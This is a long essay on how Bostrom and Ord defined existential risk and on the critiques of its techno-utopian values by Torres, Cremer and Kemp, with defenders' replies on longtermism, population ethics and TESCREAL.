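# The existential risk concept: criticisms of its values and techno-utopian assumptions

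## How existential risk was defined from 2002 to 2020, and the values in the definitions

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other outcome that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could still become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom of Oxford University introduced the term in 2002 for dangers such as nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence. Critics, chiefly the philosopher Émile Torres and the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, object that the usual definitions refer to humanity's "potential", which they think brings in contested values: that humans should become something more than human, that more happy lives are always better, and that civilisation should expand into space. Defenders answer that people can use the concept without those values, or under many theories of value.

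### Four definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one whose "adverse outcome" would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe. Whether a change is permanent is a question of fact, but "adverse" is a value term, and so in effect is "potential", because missing out on a possible future is a loss only if that future would have been good.

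The same paper shows what Bostrom meant by potential, because three of its four classes of disaster are defined in terms of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A "whimper" is one that drifts away from the things we value. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Even counting bangs as disasters assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Bostrom wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as a disaster.

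A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) added an openly evaluative word, "desirable", to the definition itself. An existential risk now threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or the lasting and drastic "destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom uses "premature" to exclude an extinction that comes after humanity has achieved its full capabilities. Premature extinction now counts whatever one's ethics, although Bostrom allows that some theories of value might find it relatively benign. He adds that the definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

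Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different kind of problem in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it is the sort of event the concept is meant to cover. But if humanity later escapes, the loss will not have been permanent. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...", where expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the future before the takeover has an expected value of 100, that life under the regime has no value, and that there is a 5% chance of regaining the old prospects. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape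 later disappears, the fall from 5 to 0 is a further existential catastrophe.

The only ethical term left in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is "value", which they describe only as whatever we care about and want in the world. Their definition also compares humanity's prospects after an event with its prospects before it. Bostrom's definition, as they read it, instead compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so that merely failing to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a society that never had much chance of a posthuman future loses little when that chance disappears, unless one thinks such a future is so valuable that even a small chance of it makes up most of the expected value.

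The definition in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the shortest, and the one most general readers will have met. Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. This definition omits the words "desirable" and "value", which appear in earlier ones. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's qualifications. Ord says that the thresholds are vague, though very little of our potential remains in any existential catastrophe, and that it was a "deliberate choice" not to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines our potential. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes elsewhere, Ord explains that the definition refers to humanity because humans are the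 only known beings who respond to moral reasons, not because only humans matter. Ord adds that the value of what humans do also depends on its effects on animals and the environment, and that "humanity" includes any new moral agents humans bring about.

### Technological maturity and the four classes

Bostrom's 2012 paper replaced the bangs and whimpers with a new set of classes, defined by reference to *technological maturity* instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that give close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, modify and enhance human biology, and run minds on computers. It need not do any of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily if it chose.

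| Class | Relation to technological maturity | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching it | An asteroid impact or engineered pathogen that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
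| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them | An encounter with hostile extraterrestrials |

Permanent stagnation is unusual among these risks because it need not involve death or even suffering. In one subclass, "plateauing", progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. People might still live well for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Bostrom counts this as a catastrophe because they would miss the benefits of mature technology, which would draw more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and of space settlement, which would bring in vastly more of both. The result could be "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Even a modest shortfall would add up to an enormous loss over billions of years.

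Ord reached a similar verdict. He argued that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then anything that simply locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes his example of an irrevocable renunciation of further technological progress. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but has disastrous results later. The comparison assumes a good deal, because we know what educated adults are like and that most are glad of their schooling, but we have never observed a technologically mature civilisation.

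According to Bostrom, "purely descriptive criteria" specify extinction and stagnation, and only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination involve norms, which makes existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". This is right about how to classify cases, since an engineer with enough data could tell whether a civilisation had reached maturity without holding any view on ethics. But Bostrom makes a value judgement in deciding which outcomes to list as catastrophes. He includes failure to reach maturity because of the great value that mature technology would plausibly make possible.

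In 2002 Bostrom considered whether we might blame technology for the largest existential risks. He rejected the idea because, under his definition, a humanity that never developed a technological civilisation would thereby have suffered a crunch: "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil." The definition thus decides the dispute in advance against anyone who regards a permanently low-technology world as acceptable, or even good.

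The same holds, with more hedging, for changes to human nature. The 2012 paper uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, because the biological species need not coincide with what we have reason to value. According to the paper, our descendants could alter themselves until they were no longer the same species, and this might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Permanently preventing such change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". This wording is more tentative than the position ten years earlier, when never reaching posthumanity was a class of existential disaster in its own right.

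### How large is the loss, and for whom?

*Transhumanism* is the view that humans should be free to change their own nature with technology, and that posthuman lives may be far better than ours. *Totalism* is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it. *Total utilitarianism* combines totalism with the claim that we should maximise total well-being. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so failing to create people wrongs nobody. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In its strong form, it is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions.

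Bostrom combined these views in an argument he published in 2003 under the name "astronomical waste". Stars burn through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds can run on computers. Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should still care more about reducing existential risk than about advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years and our choices could delay settlement by decades at most, whereas an existential catastrophe would forfeit the whole future. Lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that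 standard utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before everything else, and he explicitly limited this conclusion to them.

This result depends on totalism. On a person-affecting view, the trillions who would never be born are no loss, and sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. Bostrom judged this a huge disaster in the same range as poverty and disease, very important but not more important than everything else. If some people now living might survive to enjoy a posthuman future, how soon it arrives matters to them as well as how safely. Bostrom had already observed in the 2002 paper that if "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now, which a totalist would consider a triumph, would be a major existential risk, because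 almost all of them would be dead by then.

The argument depends little on transhumanism or space settlement. The 2012 paper repeats the calculation without either. If a billion people live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, there will be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives. Space settlement raises the estimate to 10³⁴ years of human life, and computer-based minds raise it to 10⁵⁴, but for anyone who accepts the calculation, the Earth-only figure already makes an overwhelming case. The argument does depend on the premise that a life counts equally whether or not it already exists. Bostrom introduced that premise as a simplification and declined to settle the underlying disagreement about value. From the numbers he drew a rule of thumb called Maxipok,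 which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

### Keeping options open

The same paper also makes an argument that does not depend on totals. Bostrom writes that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes for humanity. If so, there is "great option value" in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. Humanity could not correct its mistakes if it were extinct or trapped in a bad world order. Bostrom even adds in a note that humanity should ideally have the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured doing so.

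Bostrom argues that, to keep its options open, humanity should still seek "far greater technological capabilities and physical resources", along with sounder judgement, better global coordination and uncorrupted values. He ends the discussion by recommending that we maximise the chance of someday reaching technological maturity in a way that is not dismally flawed. Maturity is now valued as a means, because greater capability gives humanity more choices. Bostrom warns that some powers could be fatal if they arrive before the wisdom to handle them. However, someone who has concluded that humanity should permanently renounce certain powers will not find this neutral, because Bostrom's account counts that renunciation as stagnation.

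Bostrom also lists non-utilitarian moral grounds for condemning existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the human future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Others may appeal to people's preferences, to a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, or to God's displeasure at the destruction of creation. These are all reasons to avoid extinction, but it is much less clear how they apply to stagnation. Permanent stagnation might cut short the search for knowledge, which Adams includes in the project, without affecting justice, art or the raising of children.

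Ord built the open-ended reading into a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length. The strategy is for humanity to reach existential security, then hold a Long Reflection, and only then work to achieve its potential. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The risk must stay low because small risks accumulate. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, a twentieth of its age so far. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%.

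The Long Reflection is the period in which humanity, once safe, works out what future it wants. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had discussed the idea before Ord's book appeared, and *Quotes about the long reflection* collects the early statements. MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years before anyone took an irreversible step such as settling the stars, and hoped that people with quite different values could all support this as a goal. Ord's reasons for caring about existential risk are similarly broad. In his chapter *Existential risk*, he appeals to the betrayal of our past, the virtues and vices of civilisations, and the cosmic significance humanity may have if it is alone in the universe.

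Keeping humanity going may not serve every moral view. Lukas Gloor, a researcher quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, argues that people whose main concern is to prevent very bad futures gain from a Long Reflection only if thoughtful and compassionate people end up in control, and in that case most bad futures have already been averted. He thinks most of the expected suffering comes from futures that go wrong without anyone having chosen them. Gloor grants that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", but not enough to make it a top priority for someone who gives little credence to views that prize a very good future.

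Ord's own descriptions of the future are specific. Ord opens the book with the prospect of trillions of years in which "to explore billions of worlds", and calls present-day humanity an infant with an extraordinary adulthood ahead. Later Ord says that humanity need not rush into space even though galaxies are slipping out of reach, because each year's loss is only about a five-billionth of the whole and what counts is the "relative reduction in our potential". Even in advising patience, Ord measures that potential by the galaxies we can still reach. Someone who thinks civilisation should stay on Earth would not count a receding galaxy as a loss.

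"Potential" could be a placeholder for whatever the correct theory of value turns out to favour, or Bostrom and Ord may already have built particular values into it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later analysed the word itself, while Cremer and Kemp called the suspected values the "techno-utopian approach". The two readings differ on the contented plateau. If "potential" is a placeholder, it remains an open question whether such a world is a catastrophe, but Bostrom already classifies it as one.

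## Émile Torres's objections to "potential" and the replies, 2015 to 2026

Émile Torres, who signed early work as Phil Torres, spent years promoting the ideas they now attack. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls being a "true believer" who published dozens of articles defending longtermism, and who concluded by the end of 2019 that it was bad philosophy. Torres had first objected that "potential" is a contested value term back in 2015, while trying to repair the concept of existential risk.

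### Attempts to repair the definition

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, compared two definitions then in use. Torres called Bostrom's 2002 definition, which refers to curtailed potential, "thoroughly normative". A transhumanist may think life reaches its potential by becoming posthuman and ever more productive, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres saw no "facts of the matter" that could settle the disagreement. The other definition counts only the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, which is an objective test.

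Torres offered a counterexample to each definition. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* has gone extinct, so the extinction definition counts a welcome change as a catastrophe. In the second, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself and becomes superintelligent. The copies kill every human being, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential, so Bostrom's definition does not count the takeover as a catastrophe, although Bostrom clearly regards it as one.

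Torres tentatively proposed to count as an existential risk any global, terminal catastrophe that affects all later generations of "our current population or any future population that we care about". This handles both cases, but only because "that we care about" replaces "potential" as the value judgment in the definition. People who disagree about posthumans will disagree about which populations qualify. Torres's remedy in 2015 was to keep the values in the definition and state them openly.

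Two weeks later Torres, in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), separated how far a harm spreads from how long it lasts, which Bostrom had put on a single axis. Ageing, for instance, kills everyone alive, but the population continues. Torres also considered reserving "existential risk" for extinction but decided against it, because a repressive world regime that nobody could overthrow might rule out lives worth living as effectively as annihilation would, and humanity could not recover from either. This is still a good reason to want a concept wider than extinction.

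In *Existential risks: a philosophical analysis* (*Inquiry*), Torres later compared five definitions of existential risk and tentatively recommended choosing among them by context. "Extinction or civilisational collapse" suits communication with the public, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, based on a loss of expected value, may do more to establish the field as a scholarly discipline.

### Does "potential" mean a posthuman future in space?

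By 2021 Torres no longer wanted to repair the concept. That year Torres published a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and two essays. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in *Current Affairs*, Torres writes that "our potential" involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonising the universe, and filling it with happy minds in computer simulations. In the other essay, published in *Aeon*, Torres reduces the list to transhumanism, space expansionism and a moral view close to total utilitarianism.

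Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, conceded in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that later authors had reformulated longtermism to avoid them. The main example is Ord's Long Reflection, whose proponents would put off enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it was over. If humanity then chose never to become posthuman or leave Earth, longtermists would not necessarily think that it had destroyed its potential, and could regard the choice as one way to "spend" it.

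In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, described transhumanism as a fringe view among longtermists, some of whom would be content with a billion years of peaceful, embodied life on Earth. Torres had quoted Bostrom on the "permanent foreclosure" of any chance to transform human nature, and Ord on "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Balwit drew attention to the words "permanent" and "forever". On this reading, Bostrom and Ord want future people to be able to choose whether to transform human nature.

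Torres answered in January 2022 with *A Harmful Idea*, which imagines a world that gives up developing more "advanced" technology. People live in small green communities for the rest of Earth's history, and everyone is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunsets. Torres objected that under the prevailing definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve.

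This is an accurate reading of Bostrom, because the village is a case of plateauing. Ord's position is less clear. On Belfield's interpretation, the villagers' choice is not a catastrophe if they could still change their minds or had chosen after a Long Reflection. But Ord does count an irrevocable renunciation of technological progress as a catastrophe, and in the sentence Balwit defends, he goes on to warn that preserving humanity as it is may give up "the greater part of our potential". He would hardly write this unless he thought that much of the future's value might depend on humanity changing. Balwit is right that neither philosopher obliges anyone to become posthuman, but Torres is right that both place a high value on being able to. Someone who is confident that posthumanity would be bad has no reason to value that ability.

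Torres also doubts that the Long Reflection could happen, and in an interview for Inverse's *The Future of Earth* called the idea a "bizarre and implausible nonstarter". Balwit concedes that it may never happen. An ideal can clarify what "potential" means even if nobody carries it out. But Belfield also relies on the reflection as a practical safeguard against premature enhancement and settlement, which it cannot provide if it never takes place.

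Another employee of the Institute gave the most extreme illustration of how little longtermism has to assume about value. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* includes an imaginary person who cares only that the world should contain exactly one jar of Marmite. Even this person could be a longtermist, since to them one jar for millennia is better than one jar for a week. The example separates longtermism from transhumanism, but it also shows a drawback of neutrality about value, because the Marmite enthusiast's list of existential catastrophes would look very little like Bostrom's or Ord's.

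### Humanity as a person

In *Aeon*, Torres traces longtermism to a flawed analogy between individual persons and humanity as a whole. A gifted person who dies young misses a future that would have been good for them. Longtermists, as Torres reads them, infer that humanity has a potential of its own, and that nothing matters more than fulfilling it. Ord's comparisons of humanity to a child come close to this reasoning. But humanity has no experiences beyond those of individual people. If anyone loses when its potential is lost, it must be individuals, and after extinction those individuals never exist.

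In her reply, Balwit accepts this. She argues that potential is not abstract, because it refers to the billions of people who would not get to live. If everyone on Earth discovered that they were sterile, the living would grieve, but she thinks it would be a further misfortune that nobody would be left to laugh at a joke or listen to music.

Torres answered, "No, there wouldn't," because people who do not exist cannot starve, cry or be afraid, and nobody mourns the particular child who might have been born twenty years ago and was not. Torres also compares two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people a thousand years from now. Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million people from being born at the same date. If all that matters is the total value lost, and the totals are equal, then Joey's and Suzy's acts are equally bad, a conclusion Torres finds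 unacceptable.

Balwit's reply explains "potential" without the analogy with a person, but it weakens her claim that the concept leaves values open. If potential consists mainly of happy people who might exist, then their absence must count as a loss, which person-affecting views deny. A commenter who otherwise sympathised with Balwit's post made a similar objection, pointing out that some longtermists hold person-affecting views themselves. Torres must also accept an awkward consequence, that universal sterility would be bad only for the people alive at the time. Neither refutes the other, and their disagreement is now about population ethics, where, as Balwit says, every position has implications that most people find hard to believe.

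### "Mere ripples"

Torres's short book takes its title from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which says that the world wars, the Black Death and similar disasters, though tragic for the people affected, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres shows how the arithmetic leads to this verdict. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give a figure of 10¹⁸ expected future beings on Earth alone, which is 25 billion times the 40 million civilians who died in the Second World War. Climate change also comes to seem less important, because Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. Torres concludes that longtermists trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to neglect future ones, and suspects that this is why the view appeals to the very rich.

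Balwit accuses Torres of selective quotation, and some of her examples are hard to dispute. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, which suggests that we should perhaps view both collapse and existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Torres also quotes him as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" without the opening words "For standard utilitarians". Torres replied that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whether or not he held it, and that "unimaginably bad" plays almost no role in his theory. The second point has some merit, because rankings guide spending and the omitted sentence doesn't change Bostrom's ranking. The first doesn't excuse leaving out the qualifier, because without it a reader of the essay cannot tell that Bostrom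 was drawing a conclusion for utilitarians only.

Torres made a stronger case by quoting a working paper by Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote that we can often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years when evaluating actions. Greaves and MacAskill have since removed the sentence, as a participant noted in *Phil Torres’ article*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Balwit argues that longtermists can care about climate change without believing it could cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, just as calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not excuse the murder. She adds that almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate change, but they put their own money elsewhere because philanthropists already give $5–9 billion a year to climate causes, compared with about $200 million to longtermist ones. Torres tentatively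 agreed that climate change is unlikely to be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, and took this as a reason to reject Bostrom's definition.

A disaster can be tiny compared with the whole future and still be large enough to require action, so the comparison alone doesn't justify inaction. It does affect priorities when money is short. Balwit's answer on this point depends on current budgets, while Torres objects to the comparison itself. Torres could still rank catastrophes by the number of actual people they harm, although Balwit suggests that Torres resists ranking them at all. Extinction would still come first because it kills everyone, but its lead over other disasters would no longer be astronomical.

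The most bitter exchange concerns three sentences in a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres charged that this implication supports white supremacy, in a sense of the term used by scholars of race. Balwit answered that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves, that other things are not equal because donations go further in poor countries, and that he was giving to global poverty charities at the time. Torres thinks a theory with this implication is mistaken even if nobody acts on it. Yet Beckstead's reasoning does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. A hospital that treats nurses first in an epidemic, so that they can treat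 others, also gives some lives priority for their indirect effects. Including the far future gives those effects much more weight, which makes the conclusion harder to outweigh.

### Could the argument excuse extreme acts?

When announcing the short book *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, Torres said that its "real meat" included the contention that people might one day use longtermist ideas to justify atrocities. The main example comes from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument may decide to destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth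 ten billion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times Germany's population.

Häggström is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. He meant the case as a warning against using the argument as a literal guide to policy, and in the same forum discussion he complained that Torres repeatedly cites him in a way that suggests otherwise. His complaint about attribution is fair, but it doesn't weaken the example.

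*Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* gives a more substantial answer. A nuclear attack on Germany would probably raise the risk of global nuclear war, so the president would be wrong to think that removing one threat lowers existential risk overall. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, too weak to support such a calculation. This is surely right as advice to a president, but it depends on the facts of the case. If the attack would reduce the total risk, the calculation would still favour it, and only a moral rule against mass killing would forbid it.

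Belfield observes that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and that longtermism need not be consequentialist. That is true, but astronomical stakes make the problem much worse. Ordinary consequentialists need a large and fairly probable benefit before they will sacrifice millions of people, but when the stakes are astronomical, a one-in-a-million chance of the benefit is enough. Balwit points to the good character of actual longtermists and to their published warnings against causing harm and against trusting expected value too far. Their character is beside the point, since Torres says the target is an idea and not anyone's conduct, but the warnings show that longtermists can adopt limits, even though the concept of existential risk doesn't supply any. Torres's argument therefore succeeds against maximising expected value without constraints, but it gives no reason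 to think that someone who merely uses the concept will come to do that.

### TESCREAL and the argument from origins

Torres later extended the criticism to a group of related ideologies. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early organised form of transhumanism, and singularitarians expect superintelligent machines to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmism, according to an interview in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), is transhumanism that also aims to re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community that formed around the blog LessWrong. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres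 describes a shared "techno-utopian" vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of people among the stars. Torres and Gebru believe these ideologies are a central reason companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

The historical link between existential risk and transhumanism is well documented. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, records that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Torres notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in a journal that had just changed its name from the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, their history of the field, Beard and Torres describe its first wave as explicitly transhumanist.

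Torres overstates the link between existential risk and posthumanity in one respect. In an interview with Mindplex, Torres said that the original definition of an existential risk was "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". This paraphrase covers only part of what Bostrom feared. His formal definition, which Torres had quoted correctly in 2015, does not mention posthumanity, and the risks he called shrieks and whimpers can befall a civilisation that does become posthuman.

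Even a complete account of the concept's origins would not show what it means today. People can adopt an idea without its inventors' beliefs, and Balwit compares this to modern medicine, which has its own history of unethical experiments. Origins are still a useful guide to where inherited assumptions may survive. One can test for these by setting transhumanism aside and seeing which verdicts change. An asteroid that kills everyone is a catastrophe either way. The claim that a contented, technologically modest world is a catastrophe becomes much harder to defend, though a totalist could still object that such a world would contain fewer people. Bostrom kept that claim when he replaced posthumanity with technological maturity in 2012, so the inherited assumption can be found in the later text without knowing the history.

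Critics of the term TESCREAL usually complain that it treats a varied set of people as believers in one creed. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the term can help confused outsiders see the ideas behind Silicon Valley's arguments about AI. But an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and the label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built faster. This is a strong objection to inferring a person's beliefs from their membership of the group. It has less force against a claim about influence, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can still share a picture of a successful future. To support that claim, Torres and Gebru would need to show that this picture affects what AI companies do, and that profit and competition do not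 explain the companies' conduct equally well.

Torres's recent work is more about technology companies and everyday life than about definitions. In a July 2026 article in The Nation about the "merge" with AI, Torres warns that many people are growing used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. In 2015 the replacement of humanity by uploaded minds was a thought experiment for testing a definition, but Torres now treats something like it as a project under way.

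Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a related criticism from the humanities in *Calamity Theory* (2021). They contrast existential risk research with existential philosophy, which starts from lived, bodily experience. They object that the researchers overlook how much more endangered some communities and ways of life are than others. This objection would also apply to a definition limited to human extinction, since a people can lose its entire way of life while humanity survives. Unlike most of Torres's objections, it therefore does not depend on the word "potential".

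## Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk", 2021

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk from inside the field, whereas Torres had abandoned longtermism before attacking it. Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that researchers had mixed a contested ethical theory into what should be a study of dangers. They did not set out to refute that theory, and Cremer wrote in a forum post about the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that both of them agree with parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. They object to a small group relying on one set of values in a field that concerns everyone.

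### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, and they break it down into three claims. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, especially because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling. The second is that failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we have an overwhelming duty to avoid such a catastrophe, if necessary through exceptional actions.

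Cremer and Kemp do not say that every author in the field holds all three views. The techno-utopian approach they describe is an "ideal type", a simplified model of something that varies in practice, much as we speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ. Using an ideal type is legitimate, but it means that defenders cannot refute the account by finding a longtermist who rejects transhumanism, and critics cannot discredit a particular book by showing that the ideal type is flawed. Cremer and Kemp accept this in a note, saying that their criticisms apply to whichever elements a publication relies on. Readers therefore have to check each objection against Bostrom and Ord separately.

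Cremer and Kemp also claim that the techno-utopian approach is by far the most influential in the field. In May 2021 they counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed an alternative framework. However, older papers have had more time to be cited, and people often cite a definition without sharing the vision behind it.

Beard and Torres give a fuller history of the field, dividing it into three "waves". The first was transhumanist and totalist. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Researchers in this wave want to maximise value but have no prior commitment to transhumanism. Those in the third wave hold a wider range of ethical views and study how whole systems fail. One of them, Karin Kuhlemann, thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because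 it would harm living people, not because of the value lost afterwards.

The waves overlap, and Beard and Torres guess that longtermist effective altruists may be "a significant majority" of the field's scholars. If so, longtermism dominates, but the full techno-utopian combination may not, since the largest group's views do not depend on transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp's claim about definitions is better supported. Many third-wave researchers just talk about extinction or collapse, and Bostrom's definitions remain popular.

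### Five objections to leaving "potential" open

Cremer and Kemp grant that Ord's definition and the one based on expected value are, at least in theory, more neutral than Bostrom's, because both leave "potential" and "value" undefined. But they give five reasons why this does not solve the problem.

Cremer and Kemp say that, in practice, Ord still describes value in techno-utopian terms. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on space settlement and transhumanism, and Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, meaning a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why farming, cities or writing should bring us closer to our potential, and why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a future without industry. A commenter on Cremer's post replied that such a future would have a child mortality rate of 48.6%.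 Almost any theory of value can recognise that as a reason to abhor it, without appealing to a posthuman future. Cremer and Kemp also switch from Ord's example of a world without agriculture to a world without industry, which is much less drastic. They are right that Ord's illustrations favour one kind of future, but the case for counting collapse as a catastrophe does not depend on those illustrations.

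Another objection concerns the order of Ord's plan, which places the Long Reflection after humanity has made itself safe. If only the reflection can tell us what our potential is, we cannot know beforehand what threatens it, or when we are safe. Cremer and Kemp themselves give the best answer, which is that we can recognise some threats without a finished theory of value. Almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures. Most people would also agree on avoiding extinction, even if their reasons differ. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. This concession answers the objection for extinction and the worst dystopias, but not for permanent stagnation, because people disagree about whether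 the futures that stagnation rules out are worth having.

Cremer and Kemp also read Ord as assuming that we can reduce risk without choosing between conflicting values, which they think is almost certainly false. A transhumanist sees a risk in slowing technological progress, while others see a risk in speeding it up. Keeping options open still requires a choice between values, because nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia, and we need values to say which futures are dystopian. A defender can answer that all public policy involves such choices, and that we only need to postpone the irreversible ones until the Long Reflection. This answer works well for asteroid defence, which rules out very few options, but less well for AI, where Ord recommends research on aligned artificial general intelligence instead of delaying or stopping development. If building such a system turns out to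 be irreversible, humanity will have made an irreversible choice before the Long Reflection.

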